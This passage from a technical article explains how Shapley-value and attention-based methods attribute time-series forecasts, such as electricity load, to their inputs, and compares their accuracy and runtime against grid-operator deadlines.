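The uniqueness proof takes the payoffs as given, so the analyst must still decide what an absent input means. Lundberg and Lee define the payoff as the expected forecast given only the known inputs. If cold weather and high load go together, knowing that it is cold then also raises the expected load. Suppose yesterday's load is normally 50 + 2*C*, as in the earlier example. For *C* = 12, the expected load is 74 MW, and the forecast from the cold alone is 75 MW instead of 62. The same reasoning gives 81 MW for the load alone, and the Shapley values become 14.5 MW for the load and 8.5 MW for the cold.

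Under this definition, cold would receive a positive attribution even in the formula *L* − 5, which ignores the weather, because cold is a clue to the load. That may suit someone studying the region's demand, but it would mislead a developer checking whether the forecaster uses the temperature feed. Most software fills in absent inputs without regard to the known ones. Zhao and colleagues do this too, replacing each masked value with its training average.

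### What time adds

A week of hourly data gives each feature 168 input cells, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added cell. Exact calculation soon becomes infeasible, so software samples coalitions or uses shortcuts.

Neighbouring lags also carry much the same information. Suppose the substation's *L* is the higher of two readings from yesterday, at 17:00 and 18:00, and both are 80 MW today. If one reading returns to its usual 60, the other still supplies the 80 and the forecast doesn't move:

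| Method | 17:00 reading | 18:00 reading | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | +13 |
| Shapley, three separate inputs | +6 | +6 | +11 |
| Shapley, both readings as one block | +13 for the block | | +10 |

Leave-one-out assigned the load no influence at all. Shapley values assign it 12 MW or 13 MW, depending on whether its two readings count as one player or two, even though the forecaster, day and baseline are the same. Efficiency fixes only the sum over all inputs, so an analyst cannot rely on the values for single hours adding up to the value for the whole feature. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about their own method.

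Altering part of a sequence can also produce an off-manifold input, one that could not occur in real data. If the method replaces half a day of the weekday feature, Monday midnight may come just before Friday noon. Setting a single hour to the yearly average during a cold snap is less absurd, but the result is still unlike anything in the training data. Hertel and colleagues count such replacements among the main weaknesses of existing SHAP methods for forecasts, because a network's output on impossible inputs may not reflect how it processes real ones.

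A recurrent network such as an LSTM bases its forecast on the latest input and a memory of earlier ones. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) point out in *TimeSHAP* that ordinary Kernel SHAP changes only the latest input, so the last step gets all the credit. Treating the memory as one more feature gives all the earlier steps a single combined score. *TimeSHAP* instead alters the whole sequence and reruns the network from the start.

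Enguehard's library includes a version of integrated gradients for sequences. To score the values at time *t*, it cuts off everything after *t*, keeps everything before it unchanged and moves only the values at *t* from baseline to actual. The altered sequence therefore stays close to the real one. But the scores at each time add up to the effect of replacing only that time's values, so the method is leave-one-out along the time axis and has the same problem with neighbouring readings. A forecaster that expects exactly 168 hours also cannot run on the shortened window unless the missing hours are filled in.

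### Features, windows, events and cells

The choice of players changes the result, so it should depend on what the reader needs to know. The coarsest choice is one player per feature, over the whole window. *ShaTS* (2025) does this for an anomaly detector in an industrial plant, giving each of 44 sensors and actuators one value regardless of window length. An engineer can see which device to inspect, but not when the problem began.

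A compromise is to treat each block of time as one player. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2023) does this to explain classifiers of clinical time series. In one test it groups 120 hourly steps into blocks of 10, which also saves most of the computing time. A dynamic version uses narrow windows around important moments and wide ones elsewhere. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), a review, suggests using such windows to tell whether a model that predicts government defaults is reacting to a year of gradual decline or to a shock last week.

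A segment's value doesn't show where in the segment the effect arose. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025), which compares eight ways of cutting a series into segments, divides each segment's value by its length to get values for single time points. These values add up to the segment's value, but the equal split is only a convention.

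TimeSHAP can divide a model's output among features, events or cells. Bento and colleagues applied it to a recurrent network that detects account takeovers at a bank. The network's output is a fraud score from 0 to 1, not a forecast, and the events are logins, transactions and changes to account settings. In one case, the client's history had 286 events and the network gave the latest transaction a score of 0.84. The oldest 277 events together contributed less than the cutoff of 0.025, so TimeSHAP merged them into one block and explained the other nine separately.

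The latest transaction contributed only 0.001. A change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48, and the transaction just before the latest one contributed 0.24. The settings change was followed by a login and then a transaction, a familiar pattern in stolen accounts. The network had evidently detected the takeover before the transaction it was scoring, and an explanation limited to that transaction would have missed this. Across all the cases the network flagged, the latest event accounted for an average of 41 per cent of the score.

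To score single cells (one feature at one event), TimeSHAP first finds the important features and the important events. It then gives separate values only to the cells where the two cross and merges the rest into groups. In Bento and colleagues' illustration, two of 60 events and three of 10 features matter, which leaves 13 players in the Shapley calculation instead of 600. The shortcut relies on the important cells lying at those crossings. If a feature raises the score at one event and lowers it equally at another, its total is near zero, and the method could overlook both cells.

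### Explaining a stand-in model

Planners often think in terms of readable features rather than individual cells. A retailer, for example, wants a forecast explained by last year's sales, the recent average or a discount, not by the value 37 days ago. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) lets the user define such features, then trains a second model to imitate the forecaster.

The method creates its training data by backtesting. It cuts the historical series at many points and collects the forecaster's predictions for the period after each cut. A boosted-tree model then learns to reproduce those predictions from features such as the value one season ago, the maximum of the last few weeks, the day of the week, holidays and trend. This second model's SHAP values serve as the explanation, which can cover one forecast step, a stretch such as the next four weeks, or the forecaster's general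 behaviour.

Raykar and colleagues tested this partly on forecasters simple enough that the explanations could be checked. One of them repeats the sales of 52 weeks earlier, and the explanation correctly identified that value as the main factor. For Prophet, which accepts covariates, the explanation showed that a discount raised one sales forecast and the highest sales of the past six weeks lowered it.

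Strictly, the SHAP values describe the stand-in, not the forecaster. The stand-in's predictions differed from the forecaster's by about 1 per cent when the forecaster repeated the last value of weekly jeans sales. The gap reached 16 per cent for exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values, on daily jeans sales. The researchers found that the stand-in generally matched the forecaster less closely as the forecaster became more complex. This limits the method, because complex forecasters are the ones that need explaining. It is therefore useful to check the gap before reading the explanation.

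### Lags against horizons

NVExplain builds its table of lags against horizons from the network's internal states, without switching off any inputs. Li and colleagues slide the input window forward one step at a time and record the forecaster's internal summary of each window as a list of numbers. They measure how far this list moves at each step, which shows how much the new data changed the summary, and call the movement semantic flow. To score a lag for a given horizon, they add up the movements, giving older ones less weight, and then convert each horizon's scores into the table's shares.

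The movements of the network's state are the same for every horizon. Only the fading weights differ, and Li and colleagues set these so that forecasts further ahead draw on older data. The differences between the table's columns therefore reflect an assumption about forecasting, however sensible, and do not measure what this forecaster does at 6 or 60 steps ahead. The table is useful for seeing when the network's state changed most, but a developer who wants to know whether a forecaster uses last week's data for its longer horizons would have to alter that data and check whether those forecasts change.

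An optional second stage divides a single forecast among its inputs. It closely resembles LIME: it alters the input window while keeping the series' continuity and seasonal rhythm, then fits a short linear formula with signed coefficients for each horizon. Li and colleagues caution that these formulas can fit poorly where the forecaster is strongly nonlinear, and they leave combining lags with features to future work.

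### TempShap: which cells made the forecast better?

TempShap, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps all the axes at once. Its players are the single input cells. With 24 hourly lags and 14 weather variables, as in one of their datasets, there are 336 players. An absent cell takes the average value of its feature in the training data. The main departure from ordinary SHAP is the payoff, which is the negative squared error of the forecast:

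*v*(*S*) = −( *Y* − *Ŷ*(*S*) )²

Here *Y* is the observed value, and *Ŷ*(*S*) is the forecast when only the cells in *S* keep their real values. The Shapley formula divides the change in this payoff among the cells, separately for each forecast step. A positive value means the cell reduced the error.

The difference from explaining the forecast is easy to see at the substation. The forecast was 78 MW, and the Shapley values for the forecast were +13 for *L* and +10 for *C*. Suppose the actual load turns out to be either 74 MW or 60 MW:

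| | Actual load 74 MW | Actual load 60 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the baseline forecast, 55 MW | 361 | 25 |
| Squared error at the full forecast, 78 MW | 16 | 324 |
| Error reduction due to *L* | +204 | −160 |
| Error reduction due to *C* | +141 | −139 |

The inputs and the forecast are identical in both columns, so the attributions for the forecast would be too. The TempShap values change sign because raising the forecast reduced the error on the first day and increased it on the second. They are in squared megawatts, which an operator would find hard to interpret, but a developer can use them to look for inputs that made the forecast worse.

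The method estimates the values by setting every cell to its average, then restoring the cells one at a time in random order and recording how much each changes the payoff. It repeats this in the reverse order and averages the two results. One such pair of orderings gives the exact values if no more than two cells interact at a time, as with a linear forecaster. For other forecasters, Zhao and colleagues average over more pairs, using 32 for their main results.

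The result is too large to read, so two profiles summarize it. The first averages a feature's absolute values at each lag, which shows when in the window the feature acts. The second averages them at each forecast step, which shows how the feature's influence changes over the horizon. A third calculation finds the forecast step after which the ranking of features changes little.

In an artificial dataset, Zhao and colleagues made one feature matter only at positions 8 to 11 of a 24-step window and another only at positions 16 to 19. The profiles located both periods to within one step. In a variant of this test, methods that give one value per feature or per block of time could not separate them.

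On real data, most profiles were nearly flat, with no part of the 24-step window standing out. The profiles over the horizon were more informative. For temperature forecasts at a weather station in Jena, the ranking of features settled at step 16 for an LSTM and step 17 for a Transformer, but at step 2 for the linear model DLinear. The top feature was potential temperature (temperature adjusted for pressure) for the LSTM and the Transformer, and air density for DLinear. Each result comes from a single training run, so part of the difference between models may be chance.

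TempShap needs the actual outcome, so it can explain only past errors. A controller who receives the 78 MW forecast at noon cannot know whether *L* will turn out to have contributed +204 or −160. Ordinary SHAP can give the controller its attributions of +13 and +10 immediately, but a large positive attribution does not mean that the input made the forecast more accurate.

The restriction comes from the payoff, not from the use of cells. Zhao and colleagues also ran a version whose payoff is the forecast itself, which would work on a live forecast. In averages over many windows, switching to this payoff moved the centre of the top feature's "when" profile by at most 0.3 steps, and the top feature stayed the same in eight of nine combinations of dataset and model. However, those averages ignore signs, which is where the two payoffs differ on a particular day.

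## Can attributions be computed fast enough for live use?

A controller can use Shapley values only if they are ready before the decision. The standard method is slow because it runs the forecaster many times on altered inputs. In 2026, researchers cut the time for explaining a week-long load forecast from eight minutes to under a second by computing one Shapley value for each large block of input and training a forecaster that can handle missing inputs.

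### 4,368,000 runs for one explanation

Hertel and colleagues work out the cost of PermutationSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, for the TransnetBW load forecasts. Like TempShap, the method adds the inputs one at a time in a random order and then in reverse. To stand in for the absent inputs, however, it draws values from past data 100 times and averages the resulting forecasts. With ten random orders, one explanation takes

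2,184 inputs × 10 orders × 2 directions × 100 samples = 4,368,000 runs of the forecaster

Each run produces all 168 forecast hours at once, so a longer horizon adds no runs. A single forecast takes 4.7 milliseconds, so 4,368,000 forecasts run one after another would take nearly six hours. The measured time was only 484 seconds on a machine with one NVIDIA 3090 graphics card, presumably because the card processes many altered inputs in parallel.

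Eight minutes may be acceptable for explaining one forecast, but ranking features requires explaining hundreds. Hertel and colleagues based their ranking on 300 forecasts, which would have taken 40 hours at this speed, so they used two random orders instead of ten. Using fewer orders makes the estimates noisier. Reducing the number of inputs from 2,184 and the number of samples from 100 saves more time.

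### Grouping inputs and leaving them out

Hertel and colleagues reduced the number of players from 2,184 to 13 by adapting WindowSHAP, the block method of Nayebi and colleagues, to the 13 blocks described earlier (seven days of load and six covariates). The same calculation then takes 26,000 runs and 3.5 seconds. The attributions are coarser, since the method can credit last Tuesday's load as a whole but not the 18:00 reading alone.

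Blocks also allow more plausible replacements. The adapted method replaces a day of load with 24 consecutive hours from the training data, and it shifts the whole weekday sequence by the same number of days, so Monday midnight no longer comes directly before Friday noon. A replacement day may still not join up with the days around it, and a summer temperature curve can end up in a January forecast.

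The 100 samples are necessary only because most forecasters can't run with an input missing. A forecaster that can needs only one run for each combination of present and absent blocks. Thirteen blocks have 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, so trying all of them takes fewer runs than the adapted WindowSHAP uses for an estimate.

### SHAPformer, step by step

SHAPformer, the model that Hertel and colleagues built on this idea, is a Transformer with the same 13 blocks. It produced the December explanations described earlier. It hides inputs through attention, the Transformer's weighted mixing of the numbers for different hours. The network gives each hour *i* a score *a*ᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

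αᵢ = exp(*a*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ)

The attention weights are positive and add up to one. To hide an hour, the program sets its score to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero, and the other weights grow in proportion so that they still add up to one. If three hours have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, hiding the first leaves weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The later layers then receive nothing from the hidden hour. SHAPformer hides a past day of load by doing this for all 24 of its hours. It hides a covariate in a smaller attention step that combines the variables within each hour.

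A network trained only on complete inputs might produce arbitrary forecasts when some are hidden. SHAPformer therefore hides each block with a probability of 50 per cent, separately for every training example, so the network learns to forecast from whatever remains.

To explain a forecast, the program runs the trained network on all 8,192 combinations and combines the results using Owen values, a variant of the Shapley formula. This method treats the whole past load as one player beside the six covariates, then divides its share among the seven days. The grouping matters because splitting an input into more players can change its total, as the two readings at the substation showed.

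Hertel and colleagues call the results exact, meaning they contain no sampling error for these 13 blocks. The one remaining approximation is that hiding a past day's load also hides that day's temperature and calendar values, which the researchers assume have a negligible effect once the load is gone.

### Speed and accuracy compared

To test the explanations, Hertel and colleagues generated 120,000 artificial two-week load series from known rules. The load follows a daily curve that flattens at weekends and on holidays, with a small seasonal effect and one covariate that scales the load up or down. Two further covariates are pure noise. Applying SHAP to the rules themselves gives the correct attributions. In the table, the error is the average gap between a method's feature importance and the correct one, in percentage points:

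| Method | Load | Prices | Artificial data | Importance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PermutationSHAP | 484 s | 789 s | 1,124 s | 7.98 |
| Kernel SHAP | 137 s | 190 s | 252 s | 11.09 |
| WindowSHAP, adapted | 3.5 s | 5.9 s | 7.8 s | 5.41 |
| SHAPformer | 0.60 s | 0.73 s | 21.9 s | 1.64 |

SHAPformer's attributions for individual forecasts also have about a third of the average error of the adapted WindowSHAP's, 0.016 against 0.049 in the units of the artificial load. SHAPformer correctly gives the noise covariates almost no importance, but it underestimates the effect of the month.

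The comparison is slightly uneven because the other three methods explained a standard Transformer, which may have learned different patterns from SHAPformer. Part of their error may come from that difference. The definition of a correct answer also suits SHAPformer, because treating an input as known keeps fixed whatever that input reveals about the others. For instance, the weekday changes at midnight, so a sequence of weekdays reveals the hour. SHAPformer learns to use such clues because it has to forecast from incomplete inputs, whereas PermutationSHAP replaces each absent input independently.

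At the substation, this is the difference between attributing 10 MW to the cold and attributing 8.5 MW to it, because cold weather also signals a high load. A network trained with the load hidden half the time should learn to infer it from the temperature. Hertel and colleagues argue that their explanations are true to both the data and the model, since the model works this way when inputs are missing. But a developer checking the temperature feed would still need to change the temperature alone and rerun the forecast.

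### The price of the speed

Training on hidden inputs takes longer. On the load data, SHAPformer took 3.46 hours to train, about 13 times as long as the standard Transformer's 0.26 hours. Compared with using the adapted WindowSHAP, SHAPformer makes up the extra 3.2 hours after about 3,900 explanations, which would take more than five months at one an hour. Its main benefit is therefore a shorter wait for each explanation rather than less total computing.

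SHAPformer is nearly as accurate as the standard Transformer on load, with an RMSE of 266 MW against 263 MW, and more accurate on electricity prices, at 33.0 against 35.8 €/MWh. A bigger obstacle for many companies is that SHAPformer explains only its own forecasts, so unlike WindowSHAP it cannot explain a model already in service. Hertel and colleagues suggest that developers could train other kinds of network in a similar way, by randomly dropping inputs.

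The number of combinations also doubles with every added block. On the artificial data, which has 14 blocks instead of 13, SHAPformer is slower than the adapted WindowSHAP. SHAPformer's time rises 36-fold, from 0.60 to 21.9 seconds. Twice as many combinations and a larger network, which takes 10.8 milliseconds per forecast instead of 4.7, would explain less than a fivefold increase. Waiting times may therefore grow faster than the number of runs.

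Adding a second week of daily load blocks would bring the total to 20 and the wait to about 77 seconds, even if the time only doubled with each added block. Using one block per hour is not feasible. For larger numbers of blocks, the researchers propose going back to estimates from a sample of the combinations.

### Foundation models that already accept gaps

Some time-series foundation models accept histories of different lengths and any number of covariates, so they can run with inputs missing and need no special training. In their foundation-model study, Hertel and colleagues use this to explain day-ahead load forecasts from Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, which builds on a tabular model and treats forecasting as filling in a table.

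They divide the past load into four blocks: the last day, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, and everything older. Holidays, temperature and solar irradiance (the strength of sunlight) form three more. Each block can be shown or hidden, which makes 2⁷ = 128 combinations. To hide the oldest data, they shorten the history. To hide a more recent window, they mark the values as missing for Chronos-2 and delete the rows for TabPFN-TS. They leave out hidden covariates. When everything is hidden, they use the average load over roughly the past year as the forecast.

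Chronos-2 takes 0.066 seconds for a forecast and 5.1 seconds for an explanation. TabPFN-TS takes 5.5 seconds for a forecast and 367 seconds for an explanation. An explanation takes less time than 128 full forecasts because many of the combinations have shorter inputs.

TabPFN-TS is slower than Chronos-2 and no more accurate. Its mean absolute error (the average size of the error) is 163 MW, compared with 156 MW for Chronos-2. A Transformer trained on 8.75 years of the region's data reaches 150 MW, and repeating the load of the last day of the same type gives 326 MW. All these figures use reconstructed past weather.

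Averaged over a test year, the blocks' shares of the total attribution, ignoring signs, are:

| Block | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Load, last day | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Load, days 2 to 7 | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Load, weeks 2 to 4 | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Load, older | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Holiday | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Irradiance | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The three covariates receive only 11 per cent of the total attribution for Chronos-2 and 13 per cent for TabPFN-TS, but without them the average error rises from 156 to 214 MW for Chronos-2 and from 163 to 238 MW for TabPFN-TS. The shares are small partly because the baseline is a flat average, so the attributions also include the ordinary rise and fall of load over the day, which comes mostly from past load. The covariates matter most on days when the weather changes sharply or a holiday is near.

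The models also use the holiday input differently. This input marks Sundays as well as public holidays, and TabPFN-TS relies on it to lower the forecast every Sunday and raise it again on Monday, while Chronos-2 gets the weekly pattern mostly from past load. TabPFN-TS also generates its own calendar inputs, such as the hour and the day of the week, but none of the seven blocks covers them, so the table cannot show their influence.

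Using fewer combinations would shorten the wait for TabPFN-TS. Going through the seven blocks in one order and then in reverse takes at most 14 runs, or about 77 seconds, and gives exact values if no more than two blocks interact at a time. Using less history is also faster but riskier. With one week of past load instead of a year, the average error of TabPFN-TS on this task rises to 549 MW, worse than repeating an earlier day. Chronos-2 is already close to its best accuracy with 16 weeks, so a shorter history should speed it up with little loss of accuracy.

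Developers can already get similar explanations from standard software. Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN-TS, offers grouped Shapley values as an optional tool. Its example explains a forecast of German electricity prices made from seven days of history, with a map showing which inputs raised or lowered the forecast in each time window.

### Finer detail at the same speed

Attributions to single input cells can be computed fast enough for live use if the forecaster is small enough. Zhao and colleagues timed their method on a test with 192 cells (24 lags of 8 features). They replace an absent cell with its average, so each combination of cells takes one run, and three pairs of cell orders take 1,158 runs per window. Their small LSTM made 111,000 runs in 0.5 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, enough for about 96 windows at roughly 5 milliseconds each. At the speeds above, 1,158 runs in sequence would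 take over a minute with Chronos-2 and nearly two hours with TabPFN-TS. The version of the method that explains the forecast itself is the one suited to live use, and it takes the same number of runs.

Computation time depends on more than the number of model runs. Zhao and colleagues also timed GS-SHAP, which first groups related variables and then treats each group over a stretch of time as one player. It needed only about 800 runs but took 64 seconds, mostly for the grouping. In the tests reported in *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), which introduced the method, Kernel SHAP took 0.026 seconds per case and TimeSHAP took 2.0 seconds. Both were set to 50 runs, so the difference must come from computation outside the model.

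Another approach trains the network to produce attributions along with its prediction. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built ShapPFN, whose output is a constant plus one contribution per input. A training penalty pushes these contributions towards Shapley values by comparing the contributions of a random subset of inputs with the model's average output when the other inputs take values from random rows of the data.

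ShapPFN explained 50 cases in 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for Kernel SHAP, and its attributions matched Kernel SHAP's with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The same design without the penalty reached an R² of only 0.18, so a network whose contributions add up to its output doesn't automatically produce Shapley values. Sena and Azevedo tested classification, not forecasting, and compared attributions only on datasets with few inputs. TabPFN-TS treats forecasting as a table problem, so the approach might carry over, but a forecast with hundreds of past values is a much harder test.

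### How long do operators have?

The tightest deadlines on a power grid come from overloaded lines. PJM (2026), which operates the grid in part of the eastern United States, sets them in its transmission manual. If the flow on a line exceeds its highest limit, the load dump rating, operators must bring it down within 5 minutes, if necessary by cutting off customers. If the flow exceeds the long-term emergency rating, they normally have 15 minutes. If a simulation shows that a line would exceed its emergency rating after other equipment failed, they have 30 minutes to adjust the system.

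Industrial operators can face a new alarm every minute. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' guide to alarm management (IChemE, 2021) lists as acceptable an average of one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes of an upset. IChemE calls more than ten in ten minutes an alarm flood, a rate too high for an operator to manage. The mobile network traffic readings that Fernández Pérez and colleagues used arrive every three minutes, so an explanation that takes longer to compute is out of date when it appears.

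The table shows how much of each interval the two foundation-model explanations would take up:

| Setting | Time | Chronos-2 (5.1 s) | TabPFN-TS (367 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant upset, ten alarms in ten minutes | 1 min per alarm | 9% | 611% |
| Mobile traffic, until the next reading | 3 min | 3% | 204% |
| Line above its load dump rating | 5 min | 2% | 122% |
| Line above its long-term emergency rating | 15 min | under 1% | 41% |
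| Simulated overload after a failure | 30 min | under 1% | 20% |

These percentages are a rough guide, because the runtimes come from load forecasts and other forecasters will differ. The intervals also have to cover reading the explanation, choosing an action and carrying it out. With TabPFN-TS, an operator who waited for the explanation of a 15-minute overload would have less than nine minutes left for all three. During an overload, though, operators respond to measured flows, and the reasons behind a load forecast are unlikely to be their first concern, so fast explanations are more useful for warnings that come before the limit is reached.

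Much forecasting has no such deadline. The foundation-model study explains forecasts made at midnight for the following day, and the ward managers in the study by Rollwagen and colleagues were planning 30 days ahead. A computer can calculate these explanations before anyone looks at the forecast, so six minutes is acceptable. The total time can still become a problem for a company with many forecasts. On one machine, explaining forecasts for 100 substations one after another would take about nine minutes with Chronos-2 and ten hours with TabPFN-TS.

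A leave-one-out check is enough to answer some urgent questions, such as what the forecast would be without a suspect meter reading, and it takes only one extra run, even with TabPFN-TS.

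## Can a forecaster be built so that its reasons are visible?

Developers can design a forecasting network to compute its forecast from pieces that each belong to one input. The explanation then comes with the forecast, which avoids the errors that a sampling procedure or stand-in model can introduce when explaining a finished forecaster. However, this restriction prevents the network from combining its inputs freely. The best-known design of this kind only displays weights, while newer ones compute the forecast as a sum with a term for each input, much like the linear substation formula.

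### Weights in the Temporal Fusion Transformer

Researchers still use the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), which Lim and colleagues designed in 2019, as the standard of comparison for interpretable forecasters. Its variable selection weights show how much of each variable the network lets through at a given time step, and its attention weights show how much the network draws on each past time step.

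To select variables, the network turns each variable's current value into a list of numbers. From all the lists at that time step it computes one score per variable, and a softmax, the function that also produces attention weights, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Meanwhile, a small separate network processes each variable's list. The later layers receive only the weighted sum:

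combined(*t*) = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ(*t*) · processedⱼ(*t*),  with *v*ⱼ(*t*) > 0 and Σⱼ *v*ⱼ(*t*) = 1

Static, past and future inputs each have their own selection network and weights. Lim and colleagues forecast 30 days of grocery sales for each product in each store. Among the past inputs, earlier sales had the largest median weight, 0.324, followed by national holidays at 0.138. Among the future inputs, national holidays had the largest, 0.220, followed by promotions at 0.170.

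These weights have no sign, so the 0.220 doesn't show whether a holiday raises or lowers sales. The past and future weights can't be ranked together, because each set sums to one separately. On an electricity dataset, the customer's identity was the only static input, so it received a weight of exactly 1.000, as any lone input would even if it had no effect on the forecast.

A weight also multiplies a processed value that the reader doesn't see. Suppose a simplified network for the invented substation turns each input into a single number in megawatts, then weights yesterday's load by 0.2 and the cold by 0.8. If the processed values are 50 and 8.75, the load adds 0.2 × 50 = 10 MW to the forecast and the cold adds 0.8 × 8.75 = 7 MW. The weights make the cold look four times as important, although the load moved the forecast more. If the processed values were −50 and −8.75, the same weights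 would lower the forecast by 17 MW.

Lim and colleagues also redesigned the attention step. In an ordinary Transformer, several attention "heads" work in parallel, and each transforms the inputs in its own way before weighing them, so weights in different heads don't refer to the same thing. In TFT all heads share one transformation, so the network can average their weights into a single table of time steps against horizons. TFT has only one attention layer, to keep that table meaningful.

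The averaged tables look sensible. For electricity and road traffic, the weights peak at daily intervals. For grocery sales, the weekly pattern is weaker and the last few days get the most weight. For the volatility of share indices, the weights are nearly even, but during turbulent periods such as the 2008 financial crisis the pattern for the S&P 500 index differed sharply from its average. Lim and colleagues suggest that experts use such patterns as a sanity check, and that developers lengthen the input window if the weights peak at its start.

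At first, readable weights did not seem to reduce accuracy. In the original tests, TFT's loss for median forecasts was on average 7 per cent lower than the next best model's. But a standard Transformer clearly beat it on the TransnetBW load, partly because of the days before Christmas.

### Are attention weights explanations?

The dispute over this question began in language processing. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often agree poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights can lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation. They argued that a model's weights can be meaningful even if other weights would have worked.

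The objection that different attention weights can give the same output applies especially to forecasting, because neighbouring readings are so alike. If the substation's load was 80 MW at both 17:00 and 18:00, a weighted average of the two is 80 MW whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. The 0.9 therefore doesn't show that the forecaster relies on the 17:00 reading. A defender of attention could answer that both sets of weights fall on yesterday evening, which may be all the developer needs to know.

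Two parts of TFT's structure also make its attention weights harder to interpret. An LSTM processes the series before the attention step, so the position labelled 18:00 already carries information from earlier hours. The network also has a gated path around the attention block, and if a forecast depends mostly on that path, the weights describe a part of the calculation that has little effect on the result.

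There is some evidence that the weights improve accuracy. When Lim and colleagues replaced the attention weights, which change with each input window, with a fixed table learned in training, the loss for the 90 per cent quantile rose by more than 6 per cent on average. Fixing the variable selection weights raised it by more than 4 per cent. But weights can improve accuracy without correctly ranking the inputs by importance.

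Hertel and colleagues checked the ranking on their artificial load series, whose correct importances they knew. TFT forecast that series as accurately as a standard Transformer, so it had evidently learned the pattern. But neither its past weights, its future weights, nor any linear combination of the two resembled the correct importances. The average gap from the correct importances was 8.04 percentage points, about five times SHAPformer's but almost the same as PermutationSHAP's. The test also defines the correct importances using Shapley values, which selection weights were not meant to reproduce.

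The weights' instability is harder to excuse. Hertel and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting points and measured how much the importance values varied:

| Method | Variation on load, in points | Variation on prices, in points |
|---|---|---|
| TFT's own weights | 5.57 | 5.39 |
| SHAPformer | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| PermutationSHAP on a Transformer | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| WindowSHAP, adapted, on a Transformer | 0.40 | 0.73 |

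Some of TFT's variation may reflect real differences between the trained models, since its accuracy on load also varied more from run to run. Even so, a developer who retrains TFT on the same data could get a different ranking of its inputs and wrongly conclude that the data had changed.

Barić and Horvatić (2026), in *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems*, accept that attention can give useful summaries in carefully designed forecasters, but point out that the weights are usually positive relevance scores, often for hidden states instead of inputs. Such scores can't show which variables raised a forecast and which lowered it. On the present evidence, attention weights averaged over many forecasts are a reasonable guide to which past periods a forecaster uses, but they don't reliably explain why a single forecast is high.

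### GATSM: a curve for every feature

Since the reader needs the product of weight and value, a designer can build the network so that the products add up to the forecast. Statisticians have long done this with generalised additive models, which replace each straight-line term of a linear formula by a curve:

forecast = constant + *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + … + *g*_M(*x*_M)

Each curve depends on one input, so a developer can plot it and see the input's effect at every value. Applied directly to a time series, this would need a curve for every input cell, and no curve would take account of what happened at other times. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, solve this with GATSM, which uses the same curve for a feature at every time step and lets attention decide how much each time step counts. With a single attention head, the model is

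ŷ = Σᵤ *a*(*u*) · [ *g*₁(*x*₁(*u*)) + … + *g*_M(*x*_M(*u*)) ]

where *a*(*u*) is the weight of time step *u*, and the weights add up to one. The full model adds up several such heads. Each input cell then has a signed contribution, *a*(*u*) · *g*ₘ(*x*ₘ(*u*)), and the contributions add up to the output.

Kim and colleagues tested GATSM on eight datasets. Three involved predicting a number (energy use, rainfall and particulate pollution in Beijing), and five involved classification, such as detecting sepsis. GATSM had the best average rank of 16 models, 3.4 compared with 4.1 for a Transformer. Of the three numerical tasks, it came first only on the energy data, which has just 137 series. Its R² there was 0.493, well above the Transformer's 0.263 but about the same as a linear model's 0.482. On the much larger Beijing dataset, GATSM reached 0.583 and the Transformer 0.711. Kim and colleagues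 suspect that the larger datasets contain interactions between features, which transparent models cannot capture.

Those tasks each have a single output, whereas an operator usually needs a forecast for many steps. The extended version of *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series* (2024) includes such a test, with four weeks of hourly data as input. These are the average percentage errors for forecasts of the next 72 hours:

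| Dataset | GATSM | DLinear | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 13.7% | 11.3% | 10.4% |
| Traffic | 34.7% | 25.2% | 22.8% |
| Weather | 93.5% | 81.7% | 58.1% |

PatchTST is a Transformer that reads a series in segments. DLinear is a linear model whose weights can be plotted, although Kim and colleagues count it among the black boxes. GATSM therefore lost on all three datasets to a simpler model that is also readable, which is a serious weakness for a design whose main intended advantage is transparency.

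Kim and colleagues checked GATSM's explanations mostly by looking at them. In a simulation of tumour growth, they made chemotherapy's coefficient ten times as large as radiotherapy's. GATSM's curves correctly showed both treatments shrinking the tumour and chemotherapy having the larger effect, although its R² of 0.906 was below DLinear's 0.956. The test confirmed the direction and order of the effects but not their exact size.

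In the Beijing curves, predicted particulate pollution fell as sulphur dioxide or ozone rose above a certain level, which contradicts what people know about air quality. Kim and colleagues suggest that the training data contain few such cases, or that other features interfere, but they did not test either idea. Even without knowing the cause, a developer who sees the plot knows which forecasts to distrust, which an error score would not have revealed.

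### PatchDecomp: contributions from whole days

People who plan electricity supply tend to think in days rather than single hours. *PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) therefore divides each variable into segments, or patches, so that an explanation can refer to yesterday's prices or tomorrow's expected load.

A network first converts each patch into a list of numbers, *z*ₚ, without looking at the values in any other patch. A single attention step then forms a weighted sum of these lists for each stretch of the forecast, and a linear layer converts the sum into hourly values. Leaving out the final rescaling, and again with one attention head, the forecast for hour *h* is

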